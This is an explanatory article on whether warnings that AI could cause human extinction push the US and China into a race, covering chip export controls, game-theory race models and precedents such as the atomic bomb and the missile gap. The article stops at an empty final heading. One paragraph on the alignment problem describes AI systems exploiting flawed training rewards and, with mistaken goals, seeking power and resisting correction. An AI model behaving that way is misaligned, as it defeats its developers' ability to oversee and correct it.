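# Existential-risk warnings, the US–China AI race and export controls

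## What must one know to follow the dispute?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2022 the American government has restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. Over much the same period, some of the people who know the technology best have warned in public that it could kill everyone. Critics of those warnings argue that a technology that can destroy humanity must be extremely powerful, and that governments want powerful technology, so the warnings may have helped to start the race that the people issuing them fear. The dispute is over whether these critics are right, and whether the chip controls calm the rivalry between the two countries or make it worse.

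Officials can draw opposite conclusions from a warning such as "this technology could end humanity". One sees a reason to stop. Another concludes that the technology is immensely powerful and that somebody is bound to build it, so a rival must not get there first. They disagree about whether the first people to build it will be able to control it, which the warning doesn't settle. Being first might be worth almost anything if they can, but it is worth nothing if they can't, because they will die with everyone else.

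In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have each won the Turing Award (computing's best-known prize), signed a one-sentence statement with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who run two of the companies building AI. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). In July 2026 President Donald Trump told reporters: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, compares the two remarks in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). He finds the president's language worrying and hopes that a shared fear of disaster will bring the rivals to the table. Shared fear could have that effect, but the 2023 statement does not call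 for anyone to stop or slow down, and its comparison with nuclear war can be read either way, since nuclear weapons led first to a race to build the bomb and later to arms-control treaties.

### What the warnings are about

An existential risk is a danger that could kill all human beings or permanently end their control over their future. If people survived under the permanent control of machines, that would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody had died. Public claims that advanced AI could do either of these things are existential-risk rhetoric, a term that does not imply the claims are false.

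Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI that is good enough to do AI research could produce better AI, which would do the research better still. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. If it happened fast, a country that reached AGI a few months before its rival could have superintelligence while the rival was still catching up. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much.

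Nobody knows when any of this will happen. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since moved much earlier. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it is already here.

Since autumn 2026, American officials have used "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean AI in general. The White House said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed on the phrase at their September summit in Washington, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. So when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speaks of "military decisions that SI makes", quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he means military AI of any kind. A reader who took the phrase in its older sense would wrongly think that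 the two governments were already drawing up rules for machines more intelligent than any human.

The usual explanation for how a useful AI product could end up killing people is the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers train these systems partly by rewarding good behaviour, but the reward only approximates what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Good behaviour in training also doesn't reveal a system's goals, because many different goals can produce it, and the difference might show up only after the system is deployed. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a system with the wrong goals would have reason to gather power and resist correction. The harm would be a by-product of pursuing those goals and wouldn't require malice.

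This argument is about systems far stronger than today's, and it may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues take the danger very seriously, but they quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident that such power-seeking poses a large existential risk, or that it poses none. If the argument is right, though, the danger is the same whichever country builds the system.

### What makes a competition an arms race

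Two states are in an arms race when each builds up its power because the other is doing so, and each fears for its safety if it falls behind. Two countries might both invest heavily in AI for their own reasons, such as economic growth or better hospitals, without being in an arms race, though their spending would look much the same from outside. Arms-race framing means describing AI development as a contest between states that one of them must win. Politicians can use this framing whether or not the states are actually in an arms race.

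Arms races often begin with a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds with similar steps. Suppose the United States trains a model to find flaws in American software so that engineers can repair them. The same model can find flaws in Chinese software, and Beijing has no good way to check which use Washington intends. So China trains a similar model as a precaution. Washington sees the Chinese model and concludes that it was right to hurry. Both countries are now less safe, although neither would call its own actions aggressive.

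AI lends itself to this kind of misunderstanding because it is hard to count. Rendall and colleagues write that, unlike counts of planes and missiles, estimates of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong, so rivals may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. One example is Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the think tank's Chris McGuire calls it probably the most capable Chinese model and notes that Moonshot claims performance comparable to the best American ones. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in tests by the British and American governments, K3 scored 32.2 per cent on cyberattack tasks, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models. The test covered only hacking,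 so it doesn't prove the company wrong about other skills. American officials could therefore find support for either alarm or reassurance, depending on whether they quoted the company or the test.

A state can usually survive coming second in an arms race, since even a smaller arsenal may be enough to deter an attack. That would change if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every rival. Some analysts worry that such a system could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat these schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to get round them. Other writers expect spies to wipe out any lead before it matters. Rendall and colleagues,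 who set out both sides, add that even an unjustified fear of losing the deterrent could make a government quicker to use force in a crisis.

Some writers deny that AI belongs in this group. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, described machine learning as a toolbox with uses ranging from recognising objects in pictures to generating symphonies. They wanted the United States to lead in AI, but they couldn't see what countries were racing toward or what it would mean to "win". They were writing three years before ChatGPT. People who now talk about a race to superintelligence give a partial answer by naming a goal, but the alignment problem is a reason to doubt that a country that reached superintelligence could keep control of it.

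Commercial rivalry is different again, though newspapers also call it a "race". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for customers, staff and investors. A company that comes second can still sell its product, and it doesn't fear invasion. More importantly, companies are subject to governments. If competition tempts them all to skimp on safety testing, a regulator can bind them all at once, so careful firms needn't fear that careless ones will undercut them. No authority can do this to the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues argue that regulation can sometimes stop races to the bottom of any kind within a state, but that stopping them between states is much harder. They don't regard market competition as harmless, since it too can push developers to loosen restraints, but it is easier to remedy. This matters a great deal when a company argues against regulation at home by pointing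 to a rival abroad, because the argument turns a problem that a government could solve alone into one that it can't.

### Why chips matter

Developers train a large AI model by running it on enormous amounts of data and adjusting it a little each time, using many thousands of specialised chips working together. For at least a decade, more data and more processing power, known as compute, have fairly reliably produced better models. Running the finished model for each user and each automated task also takes compute, so a shortage of chips limits both a country's ability to train models and its ability to use them.

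Few companies can supply these processors. Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced ones and relies on a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits. All these firms are in America or in places friendly to it, which gives Washington unusual influence over who gets the processors. Taiwan's position also adds a danger, since Beijing claims the island and a conflict over it could draw in the United States.

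A chip is also a physical object that someone has to pack, ship and declare, so customs officers can hold it back. Research papers and trained models are much harder to stop, because people in other countries can download them as soon as they are posted online. Moonshot, for example, let anyone download K3's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, less than two weeks after the model's release. A government that wants to slow a rival's AI will therefore look at chips first.

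Export controls require exporters to obtain a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces US controls on AI chips.

Stopping chips at the border does not prevent remote access, in which a Chinese company rents processors in a foreign data centre and uses them over a network. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build even superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, chip controls can only delay its development, and their value depends on what people do with the extra time.

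Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that every frontier AI model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The two governments are competing while also holding talks. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its limits on chips, including those that Chinese firms rent abroad. Three days later Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, where Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

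### Two claims to keep apart

People in this dispute tend to conflate two claims. The first is that warnings of catastrophe cause racing, because officials or company heads who hear that AI could end humanity respond by building it faster. The second is that race talk changes policy, because voters and legislators who hear politicians describe AI as a contest with China come to support policies they would otherwise have opposed, such as lighter regulation at home.

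The claim that warnings cause racing and the claim that race talk changes policy need different evidence. For the first, one would want to find a decision-maker who sped up because of a warning. A researcher could test the second by giving half of a group of voters a message about beating China and the other half a neutral one, then comparing their answers. Even a very clear result would not show what effect extinction warnings have, because the race talk might come from somewhere else. If warnings feed race talk and race talk moves policy, then warnings affect policy indirectly, but each of those links needs its own evidence.

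Some talk of an AI race came more than three years before the 2023 statement about extinction signed by Hinton, Altman and others, so it owes little to that statement. In December 2019, Pascal and Hwang criticized Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate, for telling a debate audience that the country was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China". They attributed such talk to American insecurity about the country's economic and military strength, and compared it with earlier alarms over the Soviet Union and Japan. But warnings about superintelligence also predate the 2023 statement (Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014), so the dates don't rule out the possibility that such warnings contributed to the race talk.

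## How could a warning about AI push states to race?

In June 2023, soon after Hinton, Altman and others signed their statement on extinction, the scientific journal Nature ran an editorial asking people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". One of its complaints was that "the spectre of AI as an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations", since each of them wants to benefit from the machine and control it. The editors made the point in one sentence and named no government that had reacted this way. Other writers have filled in most of what lies between the warning and the race. Put together, the argument runs like this:

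1. People who warn that AI could end humanity are also telling everyone how powerful it will be. This is the part that the editors of Nature supplied.
2. Anything that powerful might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the phrase in *Superintelligence*, wrote of "complete world domination", as the online essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* recalls.
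3. No state can let a rival have such a thing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, describes this step in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter that Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) quote at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Calling AI "too powerful to allow rivals to possess", he writes, encourages a race in which safety may suffer.
4. Somebody is going to build it, so the safe course is to be first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024.

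The editors and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe this reasoning in order to condemn it. Aschenbrenner recommends acting on it.

Bostrom's book warns about losing control of machines, and it is also the source of the vocabulary of world domination, so its readers met the danger and the prize together. This makes it plausible that such warnings push states to race. But something can be dangerous without being useful to its owner. The 2023 statement compared AI with pandemics as well as with nuclear war, and no government expects a pandemic to help it dominate other countries. An official who goes from "this could kill us all" to "we must have it" is assuming that someone will be able to control it.

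Officials can also end up racing without being influenced by such warnings. Ó hÉigeartaigh points out that some people will push their country to win because they expect superintelligence. Others will consider that fantasy but still back some of the same policies, because staying ahead in an important ordinary technology seems reason enough when two powers distrust each other. So even if a race followed the warnings, that wouldn't show that the warnings caused it.

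Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried about the language of racing in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), years before the extinction statement. They examined the risks of both race talk and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict, and suggested looking for ways to describe AI that would foster collaboration. Because the paper is about arms-race framing, it supports the later steps of the argument, which involve rivals, but leaves open whether extinction warnings start the process.

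The critics disagree about how existential-risk rhetoric affects governments. The editors of Nature thought it weakened the case for regulating the industry. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes nearly the reverse complaint, that governments are convening taskforces on frontier AI and drafting risk templates for hypothetical systems while worker protections go out of date. That may be a bad use of officials' time, but it isn't racing. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* comes closer to the racing argument. It objects that talk of AGI adds "a veneer of inevitability" by suggesting that if one company doesn't build it, another will, which gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

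Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied to the editorial that an influential journal ought to consider what happens if it is wrong. If the danger is real and everyone has stopped discussing it, the harm could be enormous. That seems fair, but people who issue warnings should also consider what happens if they are wrong, and even a true warning could do harm if it hurried governments into building dangerous AI.

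### Whose survival is at stake

Securitisation theory offers one explanation of why the same danger can lead to restraint or to rivalry. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures. It works only if the speaker has some authority and the audience accepts the claim. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay from 2024, gives a toy example. Country A builds a coal plant near its border, and the smoke kills ten people a year in country B. Nobody expects B to bomb the plant, but if A fired a missile that killed five people, B might well bomb the launch site. The number of deaths doesn't decide whether a danger is treated as a security matter.

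The effect of a warning about AI depends a lot on whose survival the speaker claims to be defending. If the speaker is defending humanity, the threat is AI itself, and the natural remedies are mutual restraint and limits on what any state may do. A speaker who is defending the nation will tend to see the rival state as the threat and to want a stronger military and a technological lead. The essay takes this distinction from a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied ten cases, from the control of atomic energy to the loss of biodiversity. Sears found that where great powers failed to deal with a danger to everyone, concern for national survival had prevailed over concern for humanity's survival.

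It is hard to know how much this explains, because countries that already distrust each other are likely both to talk about national survival and to fail to cooperate. The talk could be a symptom of the rivalry. Still, Sears counts the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons as full or partial successes. Thinning the ozone layer offered no military advantage, so that success is weak evidence about AI. Biological weapons are a better comparison, because some governments wanted them and states still agreed to ban them in 1972.

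### The argument in *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner (2024) calls the control of systems much smarter than people "an unsolved technical problem", says it can be solved, and warns that failure "could easily be catastrophic". He nevertheless concludes that the United States must win. His argument, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, rests on several premises that a reader can accept or reject separately.

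A warning could push states to race by persuading them that a small lead would be decisive. Aschenbrenner's essay imagines billions of automated scientists doing decades of military research in a few years, and compares the result with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology that the essay puts 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 in a ground war of about 100 hours. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, and that a few months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion.

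The essay also argues that China could catch up by making adequate chips, building power stations faster than America can, and stealing algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. Aschenbrenner writes of what will happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", so in June 2024 he was predicting a Chinese race rather than reporting one, and he advised assuming that it was coming.

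Aschenbrenner argues that a treaty won't hold. Governments that take AI seriously enough to fear losing control of it, he says, will also understand that being months behind could mean being behind for good. Each would be tempted to break the agreement and would expect the other to do so. This is the purest form of the mechanism critics describe, because governments would have a reason to cheat on a treaty from the same belief that should lead them to sign it.

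Aschenbrenner therefore wants America to move fast now, so that its lead is long enough to allow a pause later. Suppose its developers reach a dangerous stage and want to stop for six months to check that they can control what they have built. If they were two months ahead, they would end the pause four months behind. With a two-year lead, they would still be 18 months ahead. He also thinks that once it was clear America would win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting rules on safety and proliferation.

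At least one military author has reasoned similarly. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on Marine Corps University's website, calls for a philosophy of war that would let the "Free World" win the race to AGI and also avert the existential risks "that remain for any winner".

Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how Aschenbrenner's plan was meant to work. He feared that superintelligence would make a dictatorship permanent, but an American monopoly could give the same power to a dictator in America. The plan also seems to assume that China would not attack before America built superintelligence, and that Washington could then frighten Beijing into accepting its rules, or disarm it, without unacceptable losses. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. They think an attack is more likely if one side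 could see that the other's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. Being first is therefore more dangerous if superintelligence is as decisive as Aschenbrenner assumes, and if its arrival is easy to see.

They also ask whether an American government would use its lead to work on safety at all, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. *Against Aschenbrenner* gives a reason for doubt that would apply to any president. To get the enormous state project that the plan requires, somebody has to persuade officials that the nation's survival depends on being ahead. Once officials think this way, it would be very hard to persuade them to give up some of that lead later.

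The US lead over China may also be too short to allow much of a pause. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer advances in AI, so racing ahead often speeds those rivals up. Aschenbrenner foresaw theft and wanted the laboratories locked down, but securing laboratories does little to stop rivals from imitating products that anyone can query. A six-month pause would use up nearly all of the seven-month average lead that Epoch AI measured.

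### Can whoever builds it control it?

Most people who warn of extinction ask for AI development to slow down or stop. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) list some of their demands in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and complained that competition was leading companies to cut corners. In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and others called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Roussel and colleagues use a formal model to argue that a state may pause out of pure self-interest if it thinks losing control would be harmful enough, since the state that built the system would suffer too.

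Critics can reasonably answer that listeners may not do what the speakers want. After the 2025 statement, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, objected that if America stopped alone it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". But the institute was using the race to argue against a ban, which doesn't show that the warning had made anyone keener to build superintelligence.

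A warning about the power of AI gives people reason to want the technology only if they believe it can be controlled. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into doctrines, including a "dominance doctrine" and an "extinction doctrine". People who hold either one think that superintelligence may come soon and be overwhelmingly powerful. The first group believes that whoever builds it will be able to control it, while the second believes that humanity will probably lose control.

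Few people are sure either way, though, and the uncertain cases are harder. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at between 10% and 25%. He has also described a strategy in which allied democracies build AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A person can sincerely hold both views. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

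Someone in this middle position is more likely to race if they also believe that their own side would be more careful than the rival and that the rival will go ahead whatever they do. If the rival's system is going to escape anyway, staying out of the race won't save anyone from it. A warning will restrain them only if they come to think either that nobody can control the technology or that somebody can stop the rival from building it. A credible way to check on the other side would therefore probably discourage racing more than a more frightening warning would.

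The wording of a warning also matters. The 2023 statement doesn't mention whether people could control AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a general who believes that title can't use it as an argument for building first. Who gives the warning may matter too. When the heads of AI companies sign a warning and keep building AI, an onlooker could reasonably conclude that they expect to stay in control of it.

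### Three precedents

The fear of a German atomic bomb is the obvious historical parallel. In a memorandum of March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, told the British government that a few kilograms of uranium-235 could destroy the centre of a city and that no practical shelter would protect people from it. They warned that Germany might already be working on such a bomb. Britain should start building one at once, they argued, even if it never meant to attack with it, because the best reply to a German bomb would be to threaten Germany with the same weapon. But the German army decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war. In late 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans had made little progress, yet the Manhattan Project continued.

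That supports the complaint in *Against Aschenbrenner* that security officials easily believe they are in a race when they aren't, and it suggests that good news about a rival may not stop a programme once it is running. The case is a weaker precedent for extinction warnings, because Frisch and Peierls wanted the bomb built and feared who would own it, and because an atomic bomb doesn't pursue goals of its own. The nearest thing to a warning about AI came in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went on with the work, but nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

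The "missile gap" is an example of race talk. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American politicians and officials warned that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States was ahead, but Kennedy's administration still went on to plan a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Nobody thought the missiles would escape their owners' control, so the episode is evidence about arms-race framing, not existential-risk rhetoric. AI is much harder for outsiders to measure than launchers are to count in photographs, so a false belief about who is ahead could last longer.

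Al-Qaeda is the only one of these cases in which someone said that a warning had given them the idea. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, wrote in a memo that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily they could be made. The memo was on a computer that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, obtained in Kabul after the Taliban fled in 2001. If Zawahiri's account is right, public alarm about a weapon can lead people to pursue it.

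But Zawahiri was looking for a way to kill large numbers of people, so the deadliness of these weapons attracted him. He also wrote that they had caught the group's attention because they were supposed to be cheap and simple, which nobody says about training the most advanced AI. And a government that hears a warning of extinction has to consider that its own citizens would be among the dead, whereas a terrorist group has no population to protect.

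## What do models of a technology race predict?

The people who built the atomic bomb both feared such a weapon and wanted to own it, so the two motives are hard to separate in historical cases. With game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, researchers can vary the danger of a technology independently of the reward for having it. In the simplest model, two states, A and B, each decide whether to race towards powerful AI or hold back. The payoffs below are made up for illustration. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

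| Illustration, no disaster | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| A races | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

In a simple model, two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 10 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and nothing by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and end up with 4, when they could have had 6 by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither side would keep a promise to hold back because each gains by breaking it.

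Now suppose that racing can cause a disaster in which each state loses 30 points. If one state races, the probability of disaster is 0.2, so both states lose an average of 6 points, including the one that held back. If both race, the probability is 0.3 and each loses an average of 9 points.

| Illustration, with a disaster | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | −6, 4 |
| A races | 4, −6 | −5, −5 |

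If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too (6 against 4). Mutual restraint has become stable, meaning neither side can gain by abandoning it alone. Mutual racing is also stable, because a state with a racing rival gets −5 by racing and −6 by holding back. The outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. With these numbers, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-three chance of doing the same.

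Suppose, though, that the warning also convinces both governments that AI is a bigger prize than they had thought, raising the sole racer's payoff before any disaster from 10 to 15. Racing against a restrained rival now yields 9, compared with 6 for restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma returns even though both governments believe in the danger. A warning can therefore encourage either restraint or racing, depending on whether it raises the perceived danger or the perceived prize more. In this example, each extra point on the prize offsets five extra points of loss from the disaster, so that loss would have to exceed 45 before mutual restraint was stable again.

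An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but race because they are more afraid of losing. That is possible, but the essay also argues that it is rational to ignore the risk of extinction, because everyone shares it while only the winner gets the prize. This doesn't follow, since a shared disaster would still destroy the country that raced. In the second table, the disaster hits both sides equally, and the prospect of it is enough to make restraint stable.

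### How bad the disaster has to be

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), three researchers at the think tank RAND, worked out a general version of this game in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. The country that gets there first receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. The countries have equal chances of being first if they go at the same speed, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, the extra danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

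A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, restraint and racing are both stable, as in the second table. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and the slower country still has a 30% chance of being first (x = 0.3), the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. Restraint can then last only if the loss from the danger, c, is greater than 1.6.

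This model assumes that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country whose rival is already racing therefore has no reason to stop, however large c is, and a warning of extinction couldn't by itself get two racing countries to slow down. This result depends heavily on the assumption. In the illustration, where a second racer adds to the danger, a country would do better to hold back even against a racing rival if a disaster meant a loss of more than 40. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that strategies could change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

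They also studied a longer game in which AGI might arrive in any round and ordinary AI products bring in returns until it does. The further away AGI seems, the more those returns matter compared with the final prize and danger. Predictions that AGI is close therefore make cooperation harder if the prize outweighs the danger, and easier if the danger is greater.

The model behind the argument for a self-interested pause, by Roussel and colleagues, gives a sense of how much danger it would take. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while a state that pauses to maximise safety has none. They measure the cost of losing control in multiples of the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed, their formulas give these results:

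- If the cost is below about 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause is stable, but so is a mutual race.
- Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other is racing.

A state needs far less fear of disaster to keep a pause going than to pause alone. Both thresholds also depend on how much better it is to win than to lose. If a state that loses the race without a disaster still gets 30% of what the winner gets, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 for keeping a pause going and 5.9 for pausing alone. A warning that persuaded governments that the winner would take everything would raise both thresholds again.

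Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and government summits on AI safety. They don't check whether the same warnings have also made the winner's advantage look larger, which could cancel the effect in their model.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

States also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice, and much of the later work starts from it. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise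 causes a disaster.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The e stands for enmity, or how much worse the team thinks a rival's safe victory is than its own. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. The follower would then win, with an expected payoff of almost s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which gives the follower an average of (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to challenge as long as

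s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s.

This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing its place, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and runs a 50% risk of disaster. The follower could win by dropping its own safety level to 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because its expected payoff is 0.3 either way. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be almost 0.4, compared with 0.36 for staying behind, so it would challenge.

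| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |

Doubling the lead removes the danger in this race if enmity stays the same, but has no effect if enmity also doubles. A policy meant to hold a rival back, such as an export control, therefore makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

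Both ways of hearing a warning affect enmity (e), which is the difference in value between a side's own victory and its rival's, divided by the difference between its own victory and a disaster. Imagine two governments that each value their own safe victory at 10, the other's at 6 and a disaster at 0. The first difference is 4 and the second is 10, so enmity is 0.4. If a warning persuades them that a disaster would really be −10, the second difference becomes 20 and enmity falls to 0.2. A leader ahead by 0.2 can then choose complete safety. If they instead conclude that AI is so powerful that the other side's victory would be worth only 2, with disaster still at 0, enmity rises to 0.8 and the same leader cuts its safety level to 0.25.

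### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about the teams' capabilities could make the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. When each team knows both capabilities, even two strong teams cut corners if they are closely matched. However, with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the risk falls from 56% when each team knows only its own capability to 42% when each knows both.

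In that model the slightest lead guarantees victory, which is hard to believe of research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the state with the lower score a chance to win, which shrinks as what they call the decisiveness of the race rises. A state that is ahead by 0.2 after subtracting precautions has a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and an 88% chance when it is 10. As decisiveness rises without limit, the leader's safety level approaches the same min(1, Δ/e).

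More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each side gains more by cutting corners. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. In one set of simulations, with enmity at 0.9, private knowledge became safer at a decisiveness of 6. It is therefore hard to say whether published tests of a rival's AI, like the British and American tests of Kimi K3, make a race less dangerous. A test that shows a wide gap gives both sides less reason to hurry, but one that shows a narrow gap could make them rush if officials think the next advance will decide the race.

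Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War races. During the missile gap, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without proving it, so the Americans had to guess and rushed to build their own missiles. In the satellite race, the Soviets showed what they could do by launching Sputnik. The Americans could see that the race was close, and President Eisenhower gave priority to the delayed US satellite project. But both American efforts sped up at about the same time and against the same rival, so the cases fit the model without testing it much.

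Their work partly supports the critics of existential-risk rhetoric. Enmity can be high because two states are already enemies or because losing would be very harmful, and the harm depends on how much power the technology confers. Few governments would take great risks to be first with a slightly better fighter jet. A government that comes to believe AI will decide who dominates the world may therefore behave as if enmity had risen, even if it dislikes its rival no more than before. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could increase the danger. They wrote when experts thought human-level AI was decades away, so their example of hype is now less convincing, but the mechanism could still be right.

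They also find that making a disaster more damaging never lowers the expected safety of the race and can raise it. This supports the people who issue the warnings. The gain in safety is smaller if the losing side can also cause a disaster, for example by testing a dangerous system before the race ends. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both take less care. This may well apply to AI, since a country can lose control of a system it has built without winning the race.

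### When a laggard gambles

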